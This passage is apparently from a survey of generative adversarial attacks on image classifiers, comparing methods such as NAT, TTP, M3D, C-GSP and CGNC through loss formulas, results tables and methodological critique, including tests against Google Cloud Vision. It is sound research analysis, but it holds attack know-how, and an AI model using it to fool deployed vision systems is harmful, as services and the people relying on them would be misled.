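Because LTP disturbs so few of the channels in VGG-16's attacked layer, Nakka and Alahi train each NAT generator to change only one channel, which they call a neuron:

L = ‖f_j(x) − f_j(x′)‖²

This is LTP's loss restricted to channel j. The resulting generators produce visibly different textures, one of which resembles the circles from LTP and BIA.

Fully training a generator for each of the layer's 512 channels would take too much compute, so NAT first trains each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet. It then ranks them by how well they fool a held-out network, DenseNet-121, and trains the best 40 on all of ImageNet. The table gives average fooling rates on 41 ImageNet classifiers. An attack allowed several tries counts as successful if any of the perturbed images changes the prediction.

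| Victims | BIA | LTP | NAT, 1 try | NAT, 10 tries | NAT, 40 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 64.8 | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 7 transformers | 18.9 | 15.5 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 32.7 | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

On the fine-grained tasks, NAT reaches 40.94% with one try, 17.97% with ten and 12.38% with 40.

The gain with one try is large, but it depends on picking the best of 512 candidate generators. DenseNet-121, which is used to rank them, is also one of the 16 convolutional victims. LTP needs a held-out network too, but only to choose among a handful of layers. Nakka and Alahi repeated the selection using VGG-16 itself to rank the candidates and lost at most about two points on each group of ImageNet networks. They report this check only for 40 tries, where the order of the generators doesn't matter, so it doesn't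 show whether VGG-16 would also have ranked such a good generator first.

The figures for 10 and 40 tries describe a different kind of attack, in which the attacker can submit several versions of an image and see the victim's answers to know which one worked. Any set of varied attacks would also benefit from more tries, so a fairer comparison would give the attacker four tries, with one image each from GAP, CDA, LTP and BIA. That would show how much of the improvement comes from targeting single neurons.

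The short trainings take 128 hours in total. If a full training takes 12 hours, as BIA's did in the PDCL-Attack experiments, the 40 selected generators need another 480 hours. An attacker who wants to try only one generator can skip 39 of the full trainings but still has to run the short ones to select it.

### The generator's own layers

*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) constrains the generator and leaves the surrogate and its loss unchanged. The usual generator has six residual blocks. Jeong and colleagues divided the features after each block into foreground and background, and measured how well the foreground overlapped with the real object. For BIA, the overlap fell from 36.2% in the first two blocks to 30.2% in the last two. They concluded that the generator gradually loses information about where the object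 is and spreads its perturbation over less useful regions.

Their remedy keeps a second copy of the generator, called the teacher. After each training step, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the current generator's weights θ:

θ′ ← 0.999 · θ′ + 0.001 · θ

An additional loss compares the features that the two copies produce in their first two blocks. The loss is zero while the cosine similarity between the features stays above a threshold, and it grows as the similarity falls below that threshold. After training, the attacker uses the teacher, so the attack takes no longer than before.

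The changes below are in percentage points of accuracy, so negative numbers mean a stronger attack. The variability column shows how much the overlap with the object varies between blocks, before and after adding the method.

| Method extended | Nine fine-grained classifiers | 21 ImageNet classifiers | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −15.12 | −6.89 | 2.77 → 1.51 |
| LTP | −9.15 | −6.34 | 2.59 → 2.98 |
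| BIA | −3.96 | −1.04 | 2.82 → 2.06 |
| GAMA | −2.47 | −1.12 | 2.46 → 1.41 |
| FACL-Attack | −2.27 | −1.07 | 2.19 → 1.17 |
| PDCL-Attack | −0.85 | −0.07 | 2.08 → 0.71 |

CDA and LTP benefit greatly, while PDCL-Attack hardly changes. A difference of about one point on the ImageNet classifiers is hard to distinguish from chance, since repeated runs of BIA and PDCL-Attack varied by 0.6 to 0.7 points on similar tests. Even BIA's improvement on the fine-grained tasks depends on the settings. When the teacher's weights followed the generator's more quickly, with a coefficient of 0.98 instead of 0.999, average accuracy was 51.17%, no better than plain BIA.

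The table also casts doubt on the explanation. If a steadier overlap with the object caused better transfer, the methods whose variability fell most should have gained most. But PDCL-Attack's variability fell by about two thirds and its results barely changed, while LTP's variability rose and its attack became much stronger. The teacher is also only an average of the generator's recent weights and has no other information about where the object is. The method may work mainly by making training smoother. Averaging the weights without the additional loss lowered BIA's fine-grained average to 48.46%, which is more than half of the full method's gain. However, it weakened the attack on ImageNet classifiers by three points.

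### Wrong answers that the attack corrects

A perturbation can also correct a victim classifier's mistake. In an example from Jeong and colleagues, a classifier labels a pelagic cormorant as an albatross before the attack but labels it correctly afterward. The fooling rate counts this change as a success, while a success rate computed only over images that were initially classified correctly excludes it. Jeong and colleagues therefore propose the Accidental Correction Rate (ACR), the share of initially misclassified images that the victim classifies correctly after the attack.

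Suppose a victim classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 450 of those 900, but also corrects 10 of the 100 it had wrong. The success rate on the first group is 50%, the ACR is 10%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 46%. In general, if A is the accuracy before the attack and ASR the success rate on images first classified correctly,

accuracy after = A · (1 − ASR) + (1 − A) · ACR

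The two rates cover different groups of images, so subtracting one from the other is a mistake. The paper does this for a budget of 4, subtracting the 7.9% success rate on the fine-grained tasks from the 14.4% ACR to infer a net gain of 6% in correct predictions. Average accuracy actually falls from 90.85% to 84.95%, because the victim models started with about ten times as many right answers as wrong ones.

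The ACR has little effect on overall accuracy when the victim classifier is accurate. The consistency method lowers BIA's ACR on these tasks from 10.58% to 9.66%, which changes accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The ACR is more informative when the victim makes many mistakes or the perturbation is weak. It would also need a control, since random noise must correct some wrong answers too.

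### Gains across surrogates and victims

The table compares the methods on the nine fine-grained classifiers and gives results for different surrogates where they exist. It includes the two optional modules that Zhang and colleagues published with BIA in 2022.

| Average accuracy (%) | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | 51.07 | 58.71 | 29.23 |
| BIA with attention | 40.65 | 42.68 | 20.75 |
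| BIA with random normalisation | 43.17 | 47.78 | 27.72 |
| LTP | 49.91 | 56.56 | 27.67 |
| GAMA | 48.56 | – | 27.46 |
| FACL-Attack | 44.05 | 47.86 | 19.05 |
| PDCL-Attack | 43.91 | – | 20.25 |
| NAT, one try | 40.94 | – | – |
| BIA with generator consistency | 47.10 | 47.81 | 21.17 |

The gains over plain BIA persist across surrogates. FACL-Attack beats it by 7 to 11 points with all three surrogates, and PDCL-Attack by 7 to 9 with two. But plain BIA is a weak baseline. With VGG-16, none of the later methods in the table beats BIA with its own attention module, and with DenseNet-169 only FACL-Attack and PDCL-Attack do, by less than two points. These papers leave the module out of their main comparisons. The FACL-Attack paper includes it in a supplementary test, where adding it to FACL-Attack gives 38.46%. Adding random normalisation instead weakens FACL-Attack to 50.06%, so combining improvements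 to BIA doesn't always strengthen the attack.

The choice of surrogate matters more than any of these additions. Replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 improves plain BIA by almost 22 points, about three times the gain from FACL-Attack or PDCL-Attack with VGG-16.

Results vary more across victims. NAT beats LTP on the fine-grained average but does worse on one of the three architectures, ResNet-50, where it leaves about 30% accuracy and LTP leaves about 24%. On the SENet-154 victims, NAT leaves 41% and LTP 60%. Transformers remain difficult to fool for all the methods trained against VGG-16. FACL-Attack leaves four vision transformers with accuracies of 65% to 71%, only two to three points below BIA's results. PDCL-Attack does little better than BIA on the two vision transformers it was tested on, even though the CLIP image encoder used in its training is also a vision transformer. When Jeong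 and colleagues added their consistency loss to CDA, accuracy fell by 5 to 36 points on 11 convolutional networks but hardly changed on the ten transformers, mixers and Mamba networks.

The fine-grained tasks may also overstate the newer methods' gains, as they do for BIA's attention module, which barely helps on the coarse-grained tasks. FACL-Attack, PDCL-Attack, NAT and the consistency method all use the same three fine-grained datasets in their cross-domain classification tests. The nine victim classifiers for these datasets probably started from ImageNet weights, and all have architectures related to ResNet. Testing the newer methods on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, as Zhang and colleagues did with BIA, would show whether their gains extend to victims that don't resemble the surrogate.

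## Targeted perturbations for one chosen class

A targeted generator has to make an unseen classifier give one chosen label, such as "fire truck", to photographs of anything else. TTP and M3D, the two methods covered here, train a separate generator for each target class.

### Why the chosen label rarely transfers

In the first large test on ImageNet, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) optimised perturbations on VGG-16 to cause any error, and ResNet-50 then classified only 17% of the images correctly. When the perturbations were optimised towards a chosen class instead, VGG-16 gave the chosen label every time, but ResNet-50 gave it on only 2% of images. No pair of different networks exceeded 4%. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 out of 255, more than a budget of 16 allows, so the low rates weren't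 due to small perturbations.

A targeted perturbation has to move the image into the region of one class out of 999, while an untargeted one only has to move it out of the region where the victim gives the true label. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks assign to points on a flat slice through image space, centred on one photograph. The boundary around the true class was in nearly the same place for all five, but farther out the networks gave different labels to the same points. Each network's map contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most targets couldn't be reached within the slice.

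This helps with a puzzle raised in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021). Targeted and untargeted attacks don't transfer equally well, although they should if attacks transfer because two networks have similar class boundaries. However, an untargeted attack only requires similar boundaries around the true class, while a targeted attack also requires them around the target class.

An attack that causes more errors can reach its target class less often. Inkawhich and colleagues compared two versions of their per-image feature attack, with DenseNet-121 as surrogate and VGG-19 as victim. Both push the image's hidden features towards the target class. The version that also pushes them away from the original class caused errors on 91.9% of images and reached the target on 21.7%. The version that instead moves them as far as possible from their starting values caused errors on 81.2%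 and reached the target on 29.0%.

Different networks may also rely on different parts of the image to recognise the target. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) attacked VGG-16 and used heat maps to mark the area that most supported the target label in each network. VGG-16's area covered 38% of ResNet-50's on average, and 25% of Inception-v3's. Their method attacks many blocks of the image at once so that each resembles the target by itself. This raised the coverage to 65% and 50% respectively, and the success rate against ResNet-50 from 0.3% to 16.4%. But the greater overlap may partly result from the attack's success, because a network that recognises the target will respond to the area where the attack placed it.

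### How TTP matches a class

Earlier targeted generators learned to raise the surrogate's probability for the target class. Naseer and colleagues argue that this ties the perturbation to the surrogate's class boundaries. TTP instead trains the generator to make the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images similar to its outputs for real images of the target class.

It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and q, this is

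KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

It is zero when the lists are identical, and it generally changes when p and q swap places. TTP adds both directions:

L = KL(p′‖q) + KL(q‖p′)

Here p′ is the surrogate's softmax output for a perturbed image, and q is its softmax output for a randomly drawn image of the target class.

Suppose there are three classes, the first of which is the target. The surrogate's output is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for the perturbed image and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the real one. The two directions are

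KL(p′‖q) = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.25 + 0.46 + 0.33 ≈ 0.54

KL(q‖p′) = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.88 − 0.18 − 0.11 ≈ 0.58

so L is about 1.12 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In the first direction, the positive terms come from the two classes to which the perturbed image gives too much probability. In the second, the positive term comes from the target class, to which it gives too little.

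Cross-entropy for the target class would keep pushing the output towards (1, 0, 0), while L is lowest at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The generator therefore also has to match the smaller probabilities that the surrogate assigns to other classes for real target images. The difference is smaller when the surrogate assigns the target class a probability near 1 for the real image, because KL(q‖p′) is then nearly the ordinary cross-entropy.

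The second part of the loss, L_aug, uses altered copies of the training images. TTP randomly rotates, crops, flips, recolours or greys each image, passes the copy through the generator, and projects the result into the budget around the copy. It then computes the same two-way divergence from the target images. This term penalises patterns that work only at one position or in one colour scheme. Naseer and colleagues reason that an unseen network also transforms its input in unfamiliar ways from layer to layer, so a pattern that survives these alterations is more likely to survive the network's transformations.

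A third term compares how the images in a batch relate to each other. For each pair, TTP computes the cosine similarity of the surrogate's outputs:

Sˢᵢⱼ = cos(f(x′ᵢ), f(x̃′ⱼ))

Sᵗᵢⱼ = cos(f(tᵢ), f(tⱼ))

where f is the surrogate's output, x′ᵢ a perturbed image, x̃′ⱼ a perturbed altered copy, and tᵢ and tⱼ real target images. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. If one real fire truck has similarities of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 to itself and two others, its row becomes roughly (0.40, 0.33, 0.27). The term L_sim is the two-way KL divergence between the rows for perturbed images and the rows for real ones. TTP draws the two sets of images independently, so the generator can't copy the relation between two particular fire trucks. It can only learn how alike fire trucks usually are.

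The total loss is the plain sum

L_G = L + L_aug + L_sim

Each generator trains for 20 passes over 50,000 ImageNet images, with 1,300 images of its target class for comparison.

None of these terms uses a class label, so the surrogate doesn't need to have learned any classes. Naseer and colleagues tried this with MoCo, a network that learns from unlabelled images by matching different views of the same picture. MoCo outputs features instead of class scores, so TTP applies the softmax to the features and computes the same divergences. Only the 1,300 example images define the target class. Generators trained this way transferred better than GAP and CDA generators trained against a surrogate trained with labels.

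The paper's claim that its method needs no labelled data is true of the surrogate and the source images, but someone still has to collect pictures of the target class. In these experiments, those pictures came from ImageNet's training set, which is already sorted by class. The claim that the method is independent of class boundaries is true only of the MoCo version, because with an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, TTP matches the 1,000 class scores.

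### Results for ten target classes

The main test uses ten target classes that Inkawhich and colleagues had picked at random: grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. For each target, the generator perturbs the 49,950 ImageNet validation images outside that class, with a perturbation budget of 16. The score is the share of images that receive the target label, averaged over the ten targets. The VGG-19 is the version with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, and WideResNet-50-2 is a ResNet-50 with wider layers.

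| Attack | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → WideResNet-50-2 | VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 → WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 9.14 | 15.47 | 12.61 | 3.10 | 1.29 |
| GAP | 58.47 | 71.72 | 61.82 | 16.19 | 7.78 |
| CDA | 64.58 | 73.57 | 69.27 | 16.26 | 8.35 |
| TTP | 78.15 | 81.64 | 78.25 | 45.77 | 32.63 |
| TTP, trained on paintings | 73.09 | 84.76 | 75.92 | 45.53 | 31.00 |

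All the generators far outperform DIM, but so do per-image attacks designed for targeting. CDA is close to GAP in several columns, as expected, because CDA's targeted loss is effectively cross-entropy. TTP's lead over both is largest when VGG-19 is the surrogate. Even then, it reaches the target on only 32.63% of images against WideResNet-50-2, though this is nearly four times CDA's rate.

Training on paintings raises or lowers the results by at most about five points. This is the easier kind of cross-domain transfer, because the surrogate and the 1,300 target images still come from ImageNet.

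Ten classes could be an easy sample, so Naseer and colleagues repeated the test with 100, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. TTP's success rate on DenseNet-121 fell slightly, to 77.48%, while CDA's fell to 60.34%, widening the gap from 8 points to 17. TTP's success on DenseNet-121 still varied widely by target class, with 95.20% for "lipstick" but only 49.59% for "rapeseed".

Other groups have tested the released generators on a separate set of 1,000 images and largely confirmed the results. Zeng and colleagues measured success rates of 79.5% on DenseNet-121 and 75.4% on VGG-16, and *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports 79.6% and 78.6%. Both also report success rates of only about 40% on Inception-v3, which the original comparison didn't include.

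### Augmented copies and groups of surrogates

The TTP paper's ablation tests attacks on a VGG-16 trained on stylised ImageNet, whose photographs have been repainted by a style-transfer program so that texture no longer identifies the object. With the two-way KL loss alone, TTP's success rate was more than double that of GAP and CDA. Smoothing the generator's output raised it further, the augmented copies gave a large gain, and the neighbourhood term added some more. A TTP generator trained for one pass beat GAP and CDA generators trained for 20.

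The benefit of augmentation varies widely between classes. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and an ordinary VGG-16 as victim, augmentation raised average success from 63.5% to 78.8%. A third of that gain came from "hippopotamus" alone, which rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while "grey owl" stayed at 57% and "parachute" at about 90%. On the stylised VGG-16, these last two classes did slightly worse with augmentation, although the paper states that it helps every target.

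Training against several surrogates from the same family makes the attack much more successful. Success on DenseNet-121 rose from 81.64% to 94.39% when four ResNets of different depths replaced ResNet-50, and from 45.77% to 71.41% when four VGG networks replaced VGG-19. The gain was smaller for GAP's untargeted universal perturbations, where a second VGG surrogate added only two points against a ResNet.

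A likely reason is that related networks use different features to recognise the same class. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against two DenseNets with "snowmobile" as the target class. In their unrestricted output, one generator mostly produced the vehicle's blades, and the other produced the pine trees behind it. A pattern that combines such features has a better chance of fooling an unseen classifier, which will respond to some of them. This matters less for an untargeted attack, since the pattern doesn't have to resemble anything in particular.

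Similarity between the surrogate and victim models can matter more than the victim's general strength. Perturbations trained against ResNet-152 produced the target class more often on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is the weaker classifier.

### M3D's bound on the victim's error

TTP's success depends heavily on the surrogate, and nothing in its loss accounts for how other networks might differ. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start from a bound that does. Let H be the set of all classifiers that perform well on the task, including the surrogate s and the victim b. With high probability,

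err(b) ≤ err(s) + max dis(h, h′) + Ω

where the maximum is over all pairs h and h′ in H. Here err is the attack's error, the rate at which a classifier fails to give the target label to perturbed images. The term dis(h, h′) measures how much two classifiers disagree on those images. Ω is a small correction for having only a sample of images, and the method ignores it.

The bound holds because, whenever the victim doesn't give the target label, either the surrogate also fails to give it or the two disagree. So err(b) is at most err(s) + dis(s, b), and dis(s, b) can't exceed the largest disagreement between any two members of H. Ignoring Ω, if the attack fails on the surrogate for 2% of images and no two classifiers in H disagree on more than 30%, it fails on the victim for at most 32%.

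Ordinary targeted attacks reduce only the first term. The second doesn't depend on the victim model, so an attacker can try to reduce it without access to that model.

The bound depends mostly on the assumption that the victim belongs to H. H has to be broad enough to include any plausible victim, but a broader H also contains classifiers that disagree more. High accuracy on clean photographs does not limit how a classifier labels perturbed ones. Suppose H contains even one classifier on which the attack always fails. That classifier disagrees with the surrogate on every image to which the surrogate gives the target label, so the first two terms add up to at least 100%, and the bound allows any outcome.

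Such classifiers are plausible. Some adversarially trained networks keep good accuracy on clean images and almost never give the target label, and a classifier that processed images as people do would also be unaffected by these perturbations. The bound is therefore a useful reason to look for perturbations on which networks agree, but it can't guarantee success against a victim model that the attacker knows nothing about.

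### Two surrogates trained to disagree

An attacker can't search every accurate classifier for the pair that disagrees most. M3D uses two surrogates, D₁ and D₂, and trains them to disagree while the generator learns. Both have the same architecture and start from weights already trained on ImageNet. For a clean image x with true class y, a perturbed image x′ and target class t, the method computes three losses:

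L_a = CE(D₁(x′), t) + CE(D₂(x′), t)

L_d = ‖D₁(x′) − D₂(x′)‖₁

L_c = CE(D₁(x), y) + CE(D₂(x), y)

CE is the cross-entropy, and L_d adds up the absolute differences between the surrogates' outputs. If D₁ gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and D₂ gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), L_d is 0.6.

Each training step has two parts:

1. Hold the surrogates fixed and update the generator to lower L_a + L_d. It learns to make both surrogates choose the target and to make their outputs agree.
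2. Hold the generator fixed and update the surrogates to lower L_c − L_d. They learn to disagree about the perturbed images while still classifying clean ones correctly.

If the generator finds a pattern that relies on a quirk of the current surrogates, training can raise L_d by making their outputs on that pattern differ. The generator then has to find a pattern on which their outputs still agree. TTP's surrogate is frozen, so it can't change in this way. Unlike TTP, however, M3D needs the true labels of its training images to compute L_c.

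The method also follows the theory only loosely. Two related networks can reveal some disagreement within H but not the maximum, so a generator that makes these two agree may leave the second term of the bound almost unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether training this way helps.

Zhao and colleagues' ablation provides it, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate architecture. The last column adds TTP's published results for the same victims.

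| Victim | One frozen surrogate | Two trainable surrogates, no L_d | Full M3D | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 71.26 | 76.86 | 92.41 | 78.15 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.73 | 85.07 | 94.39 | 81.64 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.36 | 79.51 | 93.85 | 80.56 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 78.88 | 80.19 | 93.87 | 78.25 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 24.18 | 31.48 | 65.36 | 30.17 |

Training two surrogates without L_d adds 1 to 7 points. Including L_d adds another 9 to 16 points on ordinary networks and 34 on the stylised one, so most of the gain comes from the disagreement.

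The first column also weakens the case for TTP's loss. That generator apparently used plain cross-entropy, the only attack loss Zhao and colleagues define, yet it matches TTP on DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50-2. It trails by two points on ResNet-152 and by about six or seven on the other two victims. CDA, which in effect uses the same loss, scored only 73.57% on DenseNet-121 in the TTP paper. Differences in training can evidently improve results as much as matching the target class's outputs does, at least with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the same control with VGG-19, where TTP's lead over CDA is much larger.

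### M3D against TTP

Zhao and colleagues compare M3D only with TTP generators trained against a single surrogate. TTP's results with four surrogates make a harder comparison:

| Surrogate → victim | TTP, one surrogate | TTP, four related surrogates | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 78.15 | 90.43 | 92.41 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 81.64 | 94.39 | 94.39 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 68.72 | 88.81 | 94.23 |
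| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 45.77 | 71.41 | 79.46 |
| VGG-19 → WideResNet-50-2 | 32.63 | 48.03 | 68.43 |

With ResNets, M3D is about as good as TTP with four surrogates. With VGG networks it is clearly better, and it more than doubles the single-surrogate result on WideResNet-50-2.

M3D and TTP cause errors at similar rates, but M3D's errors are more often the target label. Zhao and colleagues also fed scaled perturbations to the classifiers without any photograph. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, DenseNet-121 assigned the target label to 53.73% of M3D's perturbations and 33.96% of TTP's. Many of the perturbations evidently contain features of the target class by themselves. This test doesn't show how much they vary from picture to picture. Naseer and colleagues claim that TTP adapts to each image, but they support the claim only with selected examples.

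M3D also outperformed TTP on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for each image. Across five target classes, the service returned the target or a similar label for 23% to 61% of M3D's images and 0% to 26% of TTP's. The highest figure, for "bulldog", is hard to interpret because the test also accepted "dog". More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so some of the original photographs probably showed dogs already. The result for "grey owl" is more convincing, at 24% for M3D and 0% for TTP.

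Wang and colleagues included both methods in their 2026 benchmark, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The table gives the share of images that received the target label. Swin, like ViT, is a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 71.1 | 71.8 | 32.8 | 30.5 | 8.0 |
| M3D | 88.5 | 89.2 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 32.5 |

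M3D still leads on every victim, but both methods are much weaker against ViT. *AIM* (2025) also found TTP weak against vision transformers, with a best average of 5.90%, using DenseNet-169 as surrogate. The first column is surprising because TTP reached 97.02% on its own ResNet-50 surrogate in the original paper. The benchmark recommends newer, more robust ResNet weights, so its ResNet-50 may not be the network the generators were trained against.

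Both methods also require a lot of training to cover more than a few classes. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training an M3D generator takes about ten hours and 50,000 images for each target class. At that rate, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes on one machine would take more than a year, which is why other methods train one generator for many targets. *S4ST* also objects that these generators usually learn from the victim's training images, so the attacker knows more about the victim than the term "black-box" implies. TTP's results with paintings only partly answer this objection, because its examples of the target class still come from ImageNet's training set.

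## One generator for many target classes

TTP and M3D need a separate generator for each target class, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 training runs and 1,000 sets of weights. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents conditional generators as the solution. They take the target class as an input along with the image, so one network can serve many classes.

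### Labels and text as the second input

Conditioning changes the training loop in one place. For each image x in a batch, the attacker also draws a target class c at random, and the generator G learns to lower

CE(f(x + G(x, c)), c)

where f is the surrogate and CE the cross-entropy. After training, the attacker chooses c and runs the generator once.

*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) presents C-GSP, a method that specifies the target class by its label, written as a one-hot vector, which is a list with a 1 in the position of the target class and zeros everywhere else. A small network turns this list into a shorter one, and the generator attaches the shorter list to every position of the downsampled image.

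C-GSP also replaces clipping with a smooth function:

δ = ε · tanh(G(x, c))

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so scaling its result by ε keeps the perturbation δ within the budget. With ε = 16, generator outputs of 1, 2 and 3 become about 12.2, 15.4 and 15.9. A pixel close to the limit still contributes a small gradient, which it would not if it were clipped.

An earlier method, MAN, used one generator for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its developers found that so many classes made transfer difficult. C-GSP therefore divides the classes into groups and trains one generator per group. Yang and colleagues found that a generator learns less well when the classes in its group are similar, so they represent each class by its weights in the surrogate's last layer and group dissimilar classes together. To cover all of ImageNet, they train 20 generators with 50 classes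 each.

A one-hot vector contains no information about what the class looks like. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with text. The method, CGNC, passes a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion" through CLIP's text encoder, which returns 512 numbers. A small network condenses these to 16 numbers, which the generator attaches to the image features. The generator's cross-attention layers later combine the full text vector with those features.

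The ablation tests allow a comparison of labels and text with and without cross-attention. These are average success rates on four unseen networks, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate:

| Second input | Without cross-attention (%) | With cross-attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 57.4 | 54.7 |
| Text | 59.2 | 65.4 |

Text alone adds less than two points, and cross-attention makes the label version worse. Only combining text with cross-attention helps much. Replacing the text in the full network with labels lowers performance by almost 11 points, but the best text version beats the best label version by only eight.

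CGNC's lead over C-GSP is also uncertain. Fang and colleagues report an average lead of 10.1 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 17.9 with ResNet-152. But their C-GSP results for two of the six victims are far lower than those in the C-GSP paper. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they report 46.6% on Inception-v4, while the C-GSP paper reports 66.9%. With the original figures, CGNC's lead shrinks to 1.7 and 11.4 points. Fang and colleagues obtained similarly low C-GSP results on a larger set of images, so their victims may have used different weights, in which case their comparison would be fairer.

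### What sharing costs

The next table gives average success rates on six unseen ImageNet networks for the same eight target classes, with a perturbation budget of 16. It includes Dual-Flow (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a more recent method built from a much larger network.

| Attack | Generators for eight targets | Inception-v3 as surrogate (%) | ResNet-152 as surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
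| CDA | 8 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| TTP | 8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |
| C-GSP | 1 | 51.1 | 47.0 |
| CGNC | 1 | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| CGNC, fine-tuned for each class | 8 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Dual-Flow | 1 | 74.0 | 70.8 |
| Dual-Flow, fine-tuned for each class | 8 | 76.8 | 73.2 |

With only eight targets, one shared generator can match or beat eight separate ones. But the methods also differ in other ways, so sharing itself could still weaken the attacks. C-GSP's lead over CDA, for example, comes partly from the smooth projection and from smoothing the perturbation during training. The baseline results are also unreliable. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TTP averages 31.1% in the tests by Fang and colleagues but 46.0% in those by Yang and colleagues.

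Success rates fall as the number of classes grows. C-GSP's average success rate drops from 51.1% for the eight targets to 29.1% when 20 generators cover all 1,000 classes. Some of this drop may be because the other classes are harder to reach. CGNC works better with large groups. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, five CGNC generators covering 200 classes each do about as well as 20 C-GSP generators covering 50 each.

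Fine-tuning CGNC on one target class raises its success rate by an average of 17 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 10 with ResNet-152. Gains vary by class, and with Inception-v3 the rate for one of the eight targets fell from 51.1% to 49.1%. Fang and colleagues fix the text input to the chosen class and train for five more passes through the data, blanking out random patches of the perturbation so that the attack can't rely on one region of the image.

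Fine-tuning uses blanked patches and gives each class more training, so this gain doesn't measure what was lost by sharing one generator. Without the patches, fine-tuning raises the averages only to 60.5% and 62.4%, so the patches account for more than half of the gain, and they might have helped the shared generator too. The original ten training passes were divided among eight targets, while the five additional passes were all for one target. A better comparison would be a CGNC generator trained from the start on one class, with the same patches and the same amount of training.

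Fine-tuning also means that each class again needs its own training run. Fang and colleagues estimate that their approach takes more than 100 fewer passes over the data than training eight separate generators. However, each of their passes covers ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, compared with 50,000 images in the original TTP experiments.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of shared generators to limited capacity. Dual-Flow therefore starts from Stable Diffusion, a large model that generates pictures from text. It moves the photograph partway towards noise in six steps. Then it brings the photograph back in another six, using weights fine-tuned to produce the chosen class, and clips the result to the budget. Fine-tuning Dual-Flow on a single class adds only 2.8 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 2.4 with ResNet-152. (The paper's average for the second case, 76.12%,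 mistakenly includes the surrogate.) This suggests that a large enough network can be shared among classes with little loss, at least when there are eight. But Dual-Flow is slower than a typical generator because it runs a large network 12 times per image.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

A generator conditioned on labels can't target a class outside its training list, because the corresponding position in the one-hot vector was always zero during training. Text or an example image can at least describe a new class. Papers call such a target "unseen" or "unknown", which can mean three things:

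1. **Absent from generator training.** The generator never trained on this target, but the surrogate has it among its labels.
2. **Absent from the surrogate's label set.** The surrogate has no score for the class either.
3. **Absent from the attacker's whole dataset.** The images used to train the generator and the surrogate contain no example of the class, under any label.

A bird species that isn't an ImageNet label is unseen in the second sense but possibly not in the third, because ImageNet could contain photographs of that species under a broader label.

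| Method | Form of the target | Unseen targets tested in its own paper |
|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | Label | None |
| CGNC | Text | None |
| GAKer | Example image | 800 ImageNet classes, first sense |
| AIM | Example image | None, only new pictures of trained classes |
| CD-MTA | Example image | 800 ImageNet classes, first sense; classes from other datasets, mostly second sense |

None of these papers tests the third sense on its own. The house-number digits in SVHN, one of CD-MTA's test datasets, probably come closest, since ImageNet has no digit classes, although some of its photographs must contain numbers. Even for such a target, an attacker using GAKer, AIM or CD-MTA needs at least one picture of it when making the attack.

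### GAKer and AIM

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, introduced GAKer, which extracts a feature vector from a picture of the target using the surrogate without its final classification layer. The generator adds this vector, suitably transformed, to the photograph's features in each of its residual blocks. If f gives the surrogate's features, t is the target picture and δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, the generator minimises

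L = [1 − cos(f(x′), f(t))] + 0.5 · [1 − cos(f(δ), f(t))]

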